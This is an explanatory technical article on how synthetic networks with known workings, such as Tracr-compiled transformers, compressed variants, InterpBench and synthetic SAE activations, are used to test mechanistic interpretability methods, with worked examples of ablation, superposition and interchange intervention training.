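# Realism of synthetic ground-truth networks for evaluating mechanistic interpretability methods

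## Why interpretability methods are tested on networks whose workings are known

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs by looking inside it. Programmers write a language model's training procedure, but the algorithm that the trained model runs emerges from training and is spread over billions of numerical weights. Interpretability tools search a trained model and return a proposed piece of that algorithm. Some return a circuit, a small set of the network's parts that supposedly carries out a given task. Others return a list of features, the properties of the text that the network supposedly represents.

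Nobody knows the correct explanation of how the models people care about work, so researchers can't check an interpretability method's answers against it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) describe this problem for circuits in *INTERPBENCH*, since a procedure for checking circuits is valid only if it tells true circuits from false ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had the same problem with features in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They lacked ground truth, meaning a correct description of what the network computes inside, so they created data with features they had chosen. Much of the field has since done the same. Researchers build a network, or a set of activations, for which they know the answer, and test whether a tool finds it. How far a good result carries over to a real language model depends on how closely the synthetic network or activations resemble the real ones.

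### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that turns up often in this literature, it is 2,304 numbers long. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write one layer roughly as

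stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

and leave out a rescaling step. Stack the layers and the final vector is a plain sum: the initial encoding of the token plus everything that any component has added on the way. That is why it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and adds the average to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive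 numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

In a small example from *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), an MLP layer and an attention head perform separate parts of a task. The network reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", the last output is 0.5. The MLP layer writes 1 to the residual stream where the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere. The attention head, in a later layer, averages these values over all positions so far to produce the output.

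### Features, circuits and interventions

The mark in that example is a feature, meaning a property of the input or of an intermediate result that the network represents. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input (unlike the weights, which stay the same from input to input). When the property is present, the network adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by the property's strength. Gender is an old example from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

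The MLP layer, the head and the connection between them form a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task. In a language model, a circuit is a small part of a large network. One much-studied circuit performs indirect object identification, the task of finishing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

To find out whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers overwrite its activation and watch the output. They call this ablation, and they have three common choices of what to put in. Take the string "xacx" again, with its correct final answer of 0.5, and overwrite the marks that the MLP layer produces:

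- With zero, every mark becomes 0 and the network answers 0.
- With the average, every mark becomes its mean over some collection of strings. If one letter in four is "x", the network answers 0.25.
- With the value from another input, the marks become those of a second string, say "xxxa", and the network answers 0.75.

The third operation, also called interchange intervention, runs the network on one input while giving a chosen component the value it has on a second. This is a demanding test because the claim that the layer marks each "x" and the head averages the marks implies a result of exactly 0.75, which a wrong explanation is unlikely to match by chance. By contrast, almost any explanation in which the layer matters would imply some drop under zero ablation. The choice of replacement also changes how important a component looks. For the same layer and string, the answer shifts by 0.5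 under zero ablation and by 0.25 under the other two operations. Gupta and colleagues count such disagreements between kinds of ablation among the reasons to be unsure of published circuits.

### What the tools return, and why a good score settles little

A circuit discovery method automates this kind of experiment. It takes a trained network, a set of task inputs, and a measure of how well the network performs the task, often with an altered version of each input to supply replacement activations. It returns the components or connections that matter for the task. The best-known method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, ablates one connection at a time, and discards any connection whose removal changes the measure by less than a set threshold. Researchers usually judge the resulting circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full network's output when everything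 outside it is ablated.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be used without choosing a task to study. It is trained on a very large number of activation vectors recorded at one place in a network, and it learns several times, often dozens of times, as many directions as each vector has dimensions. It learns to reconstruct each activation accurately as a sum of only a few of these directions, and it gives the strength of each direction on each input. Researchers hope that these directions are the network's features.

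Researchers can score each kind of tool without knowing how the network works, using faithfulness for one and reconstruction accuracy for the other, but neither score determines which explanation of the network is correct.

The clearest demonstration for circuits comes from Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could list and test every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could be interpreted as several different sets of logic gates. They also started from candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Incompatible algorithms got perfect scores, and a single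 algorithm passed at several locations. Since even perfect scores did not identify a unique explanation in such a small network, a good score in a language model is weaker evidence still that an explanation is correct. Scores in language models are also seldom perfect. According to Barez and colleagues, a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and the shortfall alone is not enough to determine whether the circuit is wrong or incomplete.

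Careful manual analysis has had the same problem. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes addition on a clock face. One team published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were inadequate.

The evidence on SAEs is, if anything, more discouraging. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When SAEs with about 131,000 features were trained on one layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different starts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common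 SAE scores do not always distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing against known features can reveal failures that a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction score misses. The researchers generated vectors of 100 numbers, each the sum of about 20 features, which were directions drawn from a known list of 3,200. They trained four SAE designs on these vectors, giving each the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained roughly two thirds of the variance in the data, which would normally be considered a respectable reconstruction, but one of those three had found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When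 some features were far rarer than others, as they are in language, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all among the most common.

The same team then tested real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some part was fixed at random values or held close to them. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. Causal editing tests whether changing a feature changes the model's answers in the intended way. The usual scores therefore do not distinguish ordinary SAEs from partly random ones, though this does not prove that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, since the other parts of the partly random SAEs were still trained.

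Researchers can also use networks or data with known answers to test the scores they use to judge interpretability methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite of scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly on synthetic data for which each SAE's true quality could be computed. One score in the suite fell as SAEs trained for longer, and another, at some settings, fell as true quality rose. Researchers had been using both to decide which designs to build on.

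### Superposition

Part of what makes features hard to find is that a network can hold more of them than it has dimensions. It does so by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied it in about the smallest network that can do it. The network receives a vector f of feature values, most of them zero, compresses it into a shorter vector x, and tries to recover the original:

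x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying x by Wᵀ measures how far x points along each direction. The vector b holds one adjustable offset per feature. Training reduces the squared difference between f′ and f.

A case with three features and two dimensions is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, b is zero and the three directions are arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two have a dot product of −0.5.

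If only the first feature is active, then f = (1, 0, 0) and x = (1, 0). Measuring x along the three directions gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two values of −0.5 are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another because their directions overlap. ReLU sets both to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which equals f even though three features share two dimensions.

When the first two features are active together, their arrows add up to x = (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1). After ReLU the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the network recovers the right two features, but at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the network outputs zero for every feature.

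Superposition therefore reduces error only when few features are active at once. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the others. Without superposition, the network gives two features a dimension each and drops the third, for an average squared error of p. The triangle's error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If each feature is active one time in a hundred, the triangle's error is about 66 times smaller. The two layouts break even at a p of about 0.46, above which the triangle is worse.

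Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in networks they trained. When features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, it packed in more of them, and each feature switched abruptly between being dropped, having its own dimension and sharing dimensions with others. The arrows formed regular figures, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of +0.31, which ReLU would let through. A negative offset b pushes that reading down to zero, and slightly longer arrows make up for what the offset subtracts from the true feature. The team expected superposition to occur in real networks but was much less sure that the regular geometry would.

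The network described so far only stores features and reads them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, although the straightforward method needs two neurons per feature. This is called computation in superposition, and it is harder to build into a test network than storage.

Superposition matters for testing because interpretability methods have to work despite the interference it causes. A tool that measures one feature's direction also picks up parts of others. A test network in which every feature has its own dimension does not present this difficulty.

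### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition produces such neurons, because when a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to serve several features. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, so they don't prove it, though people often treat them as proof. Suppose two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But the directions are perpendicular, so each feature can be read without interference from the other, and a 45-degree rotation gives each its own axis. No rotation could do this for three features, because two neurons provide only two axes.

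Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features, and they add that methods like SAEs can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not evidence that a test network contains superposition. To establish that it does, its builder has to count the features and measure how much their directions overlap.

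### Three kinds of test object, three meanings of "realistic"

A compiled network is a transformer whose weights are generated directly from a program. Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr, a compiler that generates these weights. Researchers can check an interpretability method's explanation of the network against the original program.

A semi-synthetic network learns its weights by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting them step by step to reduce an error. Extra penalties during training force the network to follow a circuit chosen beforehand. Gupta and colleagues released 86 of these networks as InterpBench. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 semi-synthetic circuits as a benchmark to test whether AI agents can explain what each component of a known circuit does.

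Synthetic activations are made without a network. A program adds up known directions in random combinations and feeds the sums to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Korznikov's team did this, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does it on a larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Synthetic activations can test methods that look for features but not methods that look for circuits, because there is no network computation to find.

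All three objects are meant to resemble a naturally trained network, one that gradient descent has shaped on its task alone, but not all in the same way. One way is to have similar weights. Most of the weights in a compiled network are exactly zero, which no ordinary training run produces. Another is to respond similarly to interpretability methods, so that removing whatever a circuit discovery method rejects does about the same damage to the test network as to a natural one. The third is to have similar superposition, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso aim for by matching the overlap they estimate for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

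A benchmark can be realistic in one of these ways but not in another. Gupta and colleagues offer evidence that InterpBench is realistic in the first two ways, but each of its networks performs a single task and, by their own account, has too few features to show superposition. SynthSAEBench is built to have superposition, but it has no weights to compare.

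## Compiling a program into a network and compressing it to add superposition

A compiled network has the most certain ground truth of any test object, because its weights are derived from a known algorithm. But it is very unlike a trained network and, among other differences, lacks superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to add superposition by compressing two compiled networks into fewer dimensions. One of the compressed networks gave the right answers, but its internal computation no longer matched its program. Two years later, another team repeated this with different programs and found that the compressed networks never represented more features than they had dimensions.

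### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Compiling a program into a transformer requires a source language made up of operations a transformer can perform. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), for theoretical work. Researchers could already reason about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, by comparing them with finite-state machines, but nobody had an equally simple abstract model of the transformer.

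Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one entry per input position. A program starts with two sequences, tokens (the input itself) and indices (the positions, numbered from zero), and builds others from them. For the string "xacx", indices is 0, 1, 2, 3.

An elementwise operation computes a new entry at each position from the entries already at that position. For example, testing whether each token equals "x" gives 1, 0, 0, 1 when only the first and last of four tokens are "x". In a transformer, an MLP layer does this.

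Information moves between positions only through two operations, select and aggregate. Select compares every entry of one sequence with every entry of another and returns a square grid of true and false values. Each row belongs to one position and marks the positions it should read. Aggregate then averages a sequence over the marked positions, so if a row marks positions holding 10 and 20, the result is 15. Together the two operations describe a limited attention head, which gives equal weight to every position it reads and none to the rest.

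The small Tracr network that outputs the fraction of "x" so far comes from this RASP program, frac_prevs:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages is_x over those positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 for "xacx".

RASP leaves out operations that a transformer can't perform. A RASP program can't loop a number of times that depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its select operation must compare each pair of positions independently of the others, as an attention head does when it scores them.

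Weiss and colleagues could work out from a program how many layers and attention heads it needs. They checked these numbers by training ordinary transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks. The best network reached more than 99.5% accuracy on each of seven tasks and 96% on the eighth.

They also compared the attention patterns of the trained networks with those of the programs, which helps show how realistic a hand-written algorithm is. On reversal (turning "abc" into "cba"), the trained network's second attention layer fetched each token from the opposite end of the string, as the program does. The first layer, which the program uses to find the string's length, had learned some other method. On sorting, the trained networks departed further from the program. The RASP solution needs two layers, yet transformers with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy, against 99.8% with two. Removing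 a layer on reversal cut average accuracy from 99.9% to 23.1%. The one-layer sorters seem to have counted how often each symbol of a small alphabet occurred, which is enough to write out the sorted string.

A person's program for a task is only one of several algorithms that can solve it, and training may produce a different one. On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed the network's attention patterns towards the program's. The resulting networks exceeded 99% accuracy with attention patterns close to the program's, so a trained transformer can implement such a solution, though it might not learn it without the penalty.

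### Six steps from program to weights

Weiss and colleagues left the weights out of scope, and Tracr supplies them. In Tracr's version of RASP, the programmer chooses a categorical or numerical encoding for each variable. A categorical variable is one-hot encoded, which means it gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for its current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds its value as a number. If there are three possible positions, numbered from 0, the last is (0, 0, 1) in the categorical encoding and 2 in the numerical one.

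Compilation then goes as follows:

1. Tracr traces the program and draws it as a graph with a node for each operation. In frac_prevs, tokens leads to is_x, while is_x and indices lead to the answer.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are both finite, so the lists are finite too. For inputs of up to four letters, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1.
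3. It turns each node into a block of its own, using a library of hand-designed parts. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, which work as lookup tables for categorical variables and approximate the function with straight-line pieces for numerical ones. A select and its aggregate become an attention block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Each block has to come after everything it depends on, and attention layers have to alternate with MLP layers. Tracr relies on rules of thumb here, so the network is correct but sometimes larger than it needs to be.
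5. It lays out the residual stream, giving each variable dimensions of its own, and connects the blocks to it.
6. It merges blocks that run side by side in the same layer and writes out the weight matrices in the form that a standard transformer uses.

Until the last step, every dimension carries a label, such as tokens:x for the mark that the current token is "x".

For frac_prevs the outcome is a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input: one-hot codes for the token and its position, together with a constant 1 that the layers use as an offset. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. On the string "xacx", the two computed variables change from layer to layer like this:

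| Layer | What it does | is_x | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | looks up whether the token is "x" | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | averages is_x over the positions so far | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | nothing | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Two of the four layers do nothing because Tracr's transformer always starts with an attention layer and ends with an MLP layer, but this program needs an MLP layer followed by an attention layer.

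An attention head doesn't naturally produce the weights this averaging needs, such as exactly a quarter or exactly zero. It computes a score for each position and turns the scores into weights with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Tracr gets very close to the needed weights by setting the scores far apart. By default, a position that select has marked scores 100, an unmarked position scores 0, and a special start token, which Tracr places before every input, scores 50. At the last letter of "xacx", all four letters score 100 and get a weight of a quarter each, while the start token's weight is smaller by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. If select marks nothing, the start token has the highest score, so the head attends almost entirely to that token, which represents an empty result.

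Tracr also uses the start token to implement RASP's selector_width operation, which returns the number of positions a row marks. For this operation, Tracr raises the start token's score to 100 as well. If a row marks w positions, the start token gets an attention weight of 1/(1 + w). The head copies that fraction into the stream, and the next MLP layer converts it to w.

### Why a compiled network has no superposition

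The fifth step of compilation prevents superposition by giving each variable its own dimensions in every layer, including layers that don't use it. Any two variables therefore have perpendicular directions and don't interfere.

This layout also leaves the weight matrices nearly all zeros. A 14-by-14 matrix determines what the attention head in frac_prevs copies and where it puts the copy. The program needs only one entry, which carries is_x to frac_prevs, so the other 195 can be zero.

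The variables also line up with the axes, so a person can follow the whole computation by looking at the activations. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the axes would hide this, though rotation alone wouldn't create superposition.

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and components of its circuits often work by raising or lowering some of those probabilities. RASP also cannot describe this kind of computation, because it maps one sequence to another definite sequence. Its attention is all or nothing, and Tracr's transformers lack layer normalisation, the rescaling step that real transformers apply throughout.

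Unlike RASP, Tracr also mostly prevents programmers from joining two selects with "and" or "or", because a single attention head can't do this in general. Lindner and colleagues proved this for "or". When the two selects use variables in separate dimensions, one head can reproduce the combination only in special cases. A programmer can get around the restriction by merging two variables into one whose values are pairs, but the merged variable needs a dimension for each possible pair. Two variables with 50 values each would need 2,500 dimensions, more than the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has.

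Size is a problem even without such pairs. Reversing strings of up to five symbols, from an alphabet of five, takes 45 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs that sort numbers, count tokens and check whether brackets balance, but they expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model. They think a better compiler could remove several of the other limits, and they took a first step toward fixing the wasteful layout of the residual stream.

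### Squeezing frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to 6

The idea was to give each of the original dimensions a direction in a smaller space and let training choose the directions. One matrix W holds them, with a column for each original dimension. If v is the list of values in the original stream, the compressed stream is

h = Wv

and wherever a layer used to read v, it now reads

Wᵀh = WᵀWv

This is the toy model of superposition without the bias and ReLU. The diagonal entries of WᵀW give how strongly each variable is recovered, and the off-diagonal entries give the interference between pairs of variables.

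All layers share the same matrix W, and training changes only W, leaving the weights that Tracr produced frozen. Lindner and colleagues considered less constrained alternatives, such as using a separate matrix for each layer or training the other weights too. These might give more natural networks, but they would also make it easier for the network to depart from its program.

Training minimises the sum of two errors:

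loss = output error + Σ over layers (original layer output − compressed layer output)²

The output error is the squared difference for numerical answers and cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, for categorical ones. Output error alone would allow any W that led to correct answers, so the second term is meant to keep each layer close to what it computed before compression. The team weighted the two terms equally and found that other weightings made little difference. A run took 300,000 training steps, or one to four hours on two processor cores.

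With 6 dimensions in place of 14, frac_prevs did its task essentially as well as the original. Below 6 it got worse.

Lindner and colleagues looked at a version compressed to 8 dimensions to see which variables shared dimensions. The three that matter most for the answer (tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs) mostly had their own. The variables for "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need to tell apart, had disappeared. The variables for the different positions overlapped, as the toy model would predict, since each is usually 0 and no two are ever 1 together.

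The directions for tokens:x and is_x also partly coincided, a kind of overlap that the toy model, with its unrelated features, hadn't produced. After the first MLP layer, both variables are 1 at exactly the same positions, so confusing them does little harm. In a network that computes in several steps, many variables will be near copies of earlier ones, and a test that treats features as independent misses this.

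The team compared these results with principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way of compressing data, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. PCA with 8 components didn't isolate the variables that the task needs or discard the letters that it doesn't. Choosing directions by variance alone does little to protect the answer, which is the fraction of "x" so far. If the four letters are equally common, that fraction has a variance of about 0.19 at the first letter but only about 0.05 by the fourth. The mark for "a", which the task doesn't need, has a variance of about 0.19 at every position.

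For frac_prevs, the procedure did much of what its designers wanted. The network became smaller, still worked and now had overlapping directions. Because the variables were still labeled, it was possible to see which ones overlapped.

### The sorting network that changed its encoding

The second test case was sort_unique, which sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, and that count is the number's target position. In the list 3, 1, 2, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so 3 goes to the last place, 1 to the first and 2 to the middle. The first attention layer and first MLP layer do the counting, and the second attention layer moves each number to its target position.

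The compressed version sorted almost perfectly. Lindner and colleagues checked whether it still used the compiled method by comparing each layer's outputs before and after compression. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average stayed around 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. More training didn't eliminate the difference, even though the training loss penalised it.

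They traced the mismatch to a single variable, the target position. Tracr had encoded it categorically, with one dimension for each possible position. The compressed network used only one dimension for it, so the network seems to have switched to storing the target position as a number.

The broad algorithm may well have survived compression. As far as the team could tell, the network still worked out a target position for each number and then moved the number there, so a circuit discovery method that returned the counting layers and the moving head would probably still be correct. But Tracr's feature labels were wrong for this network. If a tool returned a single direction along which the target position increases, it would be right about the network, but a researcher using Tracr's labels would score it as a failure.

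Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the labels are no longer an exact ground truth. The discrepancy arose even though training could adjust only one matrix, with every other weight frozen and a penalty applied at each layer. It did not show up in the network's accuracy and was found by comparing the network with the uncompressed original. Anyone who wants to use compressed networks as test objects would have to make the same comparison for each one. They also see an opportunity, because such discrepancies might reveal which encodings networks prefer without anyone having to reverse-engineer a whole model.

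### Counting features with entropy

Lindner and colleagues inspected WᵀW by eye and didn't quantify the resulting superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of superposition in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and tried it on compressed Tracr networks, among other things. The measure doesn't require knowing the features in advance, so it can also be applied to ordinary networks.

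The procedure begins by training an SAE on the activations of a layer with N neurons or dimensions. For each SAE feature, one adds up its activation over many inputs and divides by the total for all features. The result, pᵢ, is that feature's share of the activity. The measure then uses the entropy of these shares, which is low when a few features dominate and high when the activity is spread evenly:

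F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

ψ = F / N

F is the effective number of features. If four features each have a quarter of the activity, F is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. Under that interpretation, a ψ above 1 means superposition. In a layer of two neurons, ψ is 2 when the four features are equally active and about 1.3 when one has 70% of the activity.

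To validate the measure, they trained 100 copies of the toy model, each squeezing 20 features into 5 neurons, and varied how often the features were active. They calculated reference values directly from the weights. Then they trained SAEs on the activations and computed ψ from those alone, as one would have to in a real network. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. An older measure, based on the size of the weights, failed the same test, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the correct ones ran from 1 to 4.

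They also checked whether F grows with the size of the SAE. On small networks trained to compute parities (whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones), F levelled off as the SAE grew if the penalty for using many features was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept rising because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces. They also distinguished ψ from polysemanticity by testing dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. Dropout is known to make neurons polysemantic by spreading each feature over several of them, yet it lowered F by up to half.

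These checks support using ψ to compare networks measured in the same way, as Bereska and colleagues recommend. They give weaker support for interpreting a particular value, such as 1. A correlation of 0.94 shows that ψ rises and falls with the reference values, but ψ could still be too high or too low throughout. F also ignores the directions of the features, so two that overlap count the same as two that are perpendicular, and it gives little weight to rare features, which are the easiest for a network to pack together.

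### Compressed programs stop at one feature per dimension

Bereska and colleagues compiled two programs with Tracr, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it, with five symbols and a maximum length of five. They compressed both to various sizes and also trained transformers of matching design on the same tasks from scratch. In the original compression method by Lindner and colleagues, layers read WᵀWv. Bereska and colleagues changed this to ReLU(WᵀWv), which ought to favour superposition because the ReLU sets small negative interference to zero, as it does in the toy model.

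Before compression, the reversal network had a ψ of about 0.3, which means that most of its 45 dimensions were redundant. As the team removed dimensions, ψ rose towards 1 but did not exceed it in either task. When ψ stopped rising, F was about 12 for reversal and about 10 for sorting, in both the compiled and the trained networks. With further compression, F fell in proportion to the number of dimensions, and accuracy declined and then collapsed.

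Bereska and colleagues had hoped to produce networks with many different levels of superposition on which to test their measure. They attribute the failure to algorithmic tasks lacking the sparsity that superposition needs. A program that reverses a sequence, for example, uses the same variables on every input and at every position. Superposition would therefore cause constant interference, rather than the occasional interference that a network can tolerate.

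They offer this as the likely cause but didn't test it by changing the sparsity. They also take the result as indirect evidence for the measure, since ψ stayed low where, in theory, superposition shouldn't occur. These two inferences depend on each other, because concluding that the tasks resist superposition requires ψ to be accurate near 1, while counting the result in favour of ψ requires the tasks to resist superposition. The collapse in accuracy is more independent evidence, because it came at about the point where F reached N and doesn't depend on an SAE.

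### Overlap without extra features

Lindner and colleagues reported superposition in a compressed Tracr network, and Bereska and colleagues found none in theirs. Part of the conflict is over what "superposition" means. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses a definition that requires the features' directions to overlap and a single decoder to read every feature back accurately enough. The number of readable features per dimension is a separate quantity, so a set of features can meet the definition even if there are fewer features than dimensions.

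Lindner and colleagues looked at overlap, while Bereska and colleagues asked whether features outnumber dimensions, a test that frac_prevs might also have failed. In the version with 8 dimensions, training had discarded three of the 14 original variables, leaving at most 11. Of those, one is a constant and is_x is nearly a copy of tokens:x. It is hard to tell whether the rest amount to more than 8 distinct features, and nobody has computed ψ for that network.

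The tasks differ as well, and so does the compression, but the change in compression makes the conflict harder to explain. Shi and colleagues work through a case that shows how much a ReLU should help. Store two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU applied to h recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second, unless both are active at once. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, the share of a feature's variance that this recovers is

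R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers half the variance, however rare the features are. Bereska and colleagues had the ReLU in their readout and still saw no extra features.

The formula gives some support to their explanation. In an alphabet of five equally common symbols, p is 0.2 for each symbol and R² falls to 0.75, which is too low for a program that must compute exact answers.

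But the formula assumes that the features are independent, and the variables in a Tracr network often aren't. In a one-hot code exactly one entry is active at a time, so two entries with opposite directions never cancel, and the ReLU recovers both perfectly whatever p is. Five such entries fit into three dimensions without error, with two opposite pairs taking one dimension each and the fifth entry taking the third. This is why the position marks in frac_prevs could overlap safely. The reversal and sorting networks also depend on one-hot codes, so they too could in principle have represented more features than dimensions, and a lack of sparsity can't be the whole reason that they never did.

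Training may have failed to find such an arrangement. Alternatively, compression may have changed how the variables were encoded, as it did in the compressed sorter of Lindner and colleagues, where a variable that had occupied one dimension per position became a single number. This kind of change reduces the number of features along with the number of dimensions, so ψ could stay at or below 1 however far the network was compressed. Bereska and colleagues used a training loss that put a hundred times more weight on matching the original layers than on the output. That should discourage a change of encoding, though the layer penalty in Lindner and colleagues' experiment hadn't prevented one. Comparing the networks Bereska and colleagues compressed with the originals, layer by layer, would show whether the encoding changed again.

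## Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Compression only rearranges a compiled network. Gupta and colleagues point out that any component Tracr left at zero is still zero afterwards. A more thorough approach is to start from random weights and train all of them, using the compiled network as a reference. The training compares how the two networks respond to interventions, not their activations, so the new network can encode a variable in any way that works. For example, it could switch from a categorical code to a single number, as the compressed sorter did. The drawback is that the builder knows which component computes a variable, but not which direction inside that component represents it.

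### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the basic technique, interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They wanted to improve networks using what people already know about the structure of a task, not to build networks for testing interpretability methods.

IIT needs a high-level model, which is a program with named intermediate variables, and a low-level network, which does the learning. It also needs an alignment, a map that assigns some part of the network to each intermediate variable. A training step then goes as follows:

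1. Draw two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Run the high-level model on the base, but give one intermediate variable the value it has on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but give the part aligned with that variable the activations it has on the source.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the high-level model's.

In the earlier example, with "xacx" as the base and "xxxa" as the source, swapping the marks gives 0.75. If the network outputs 0.6 under the matching swap, training pushes it towards 0.75. In symbols, with V for the variable and Π(V) for the part aligned with it:

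IIT loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss(program on b with V from s, network on b with Π(V) from s)

The swapped part's activations come from the source run and everything else comes from the base run, so training adjusts the weights before the swapped part through both runs.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false, and a positive output means true:

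h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The network gets all four inputs right. The high-level model has one variable for p, aligned with h₁, and another for q, aligned with h₂. If the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we swap the variable for p, the high-level model has p = true from the source and q = true from the base, so it outputs true. The same swap gives the network h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, so its output is −0.05, which means false. Each hidden unit also carries a little of the other input, and the output doesn't get past zero without that contribution. No ordinary input produces this pair of hidden values, so testing on ordinary inputs can't expose the problem.

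Two variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs give 32 swaps to test, and the network fails 6. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the two models give the same output, is 81.25%. A single IIT update raised it to 100% without changing any of the network's outputs when nothing is swapped.

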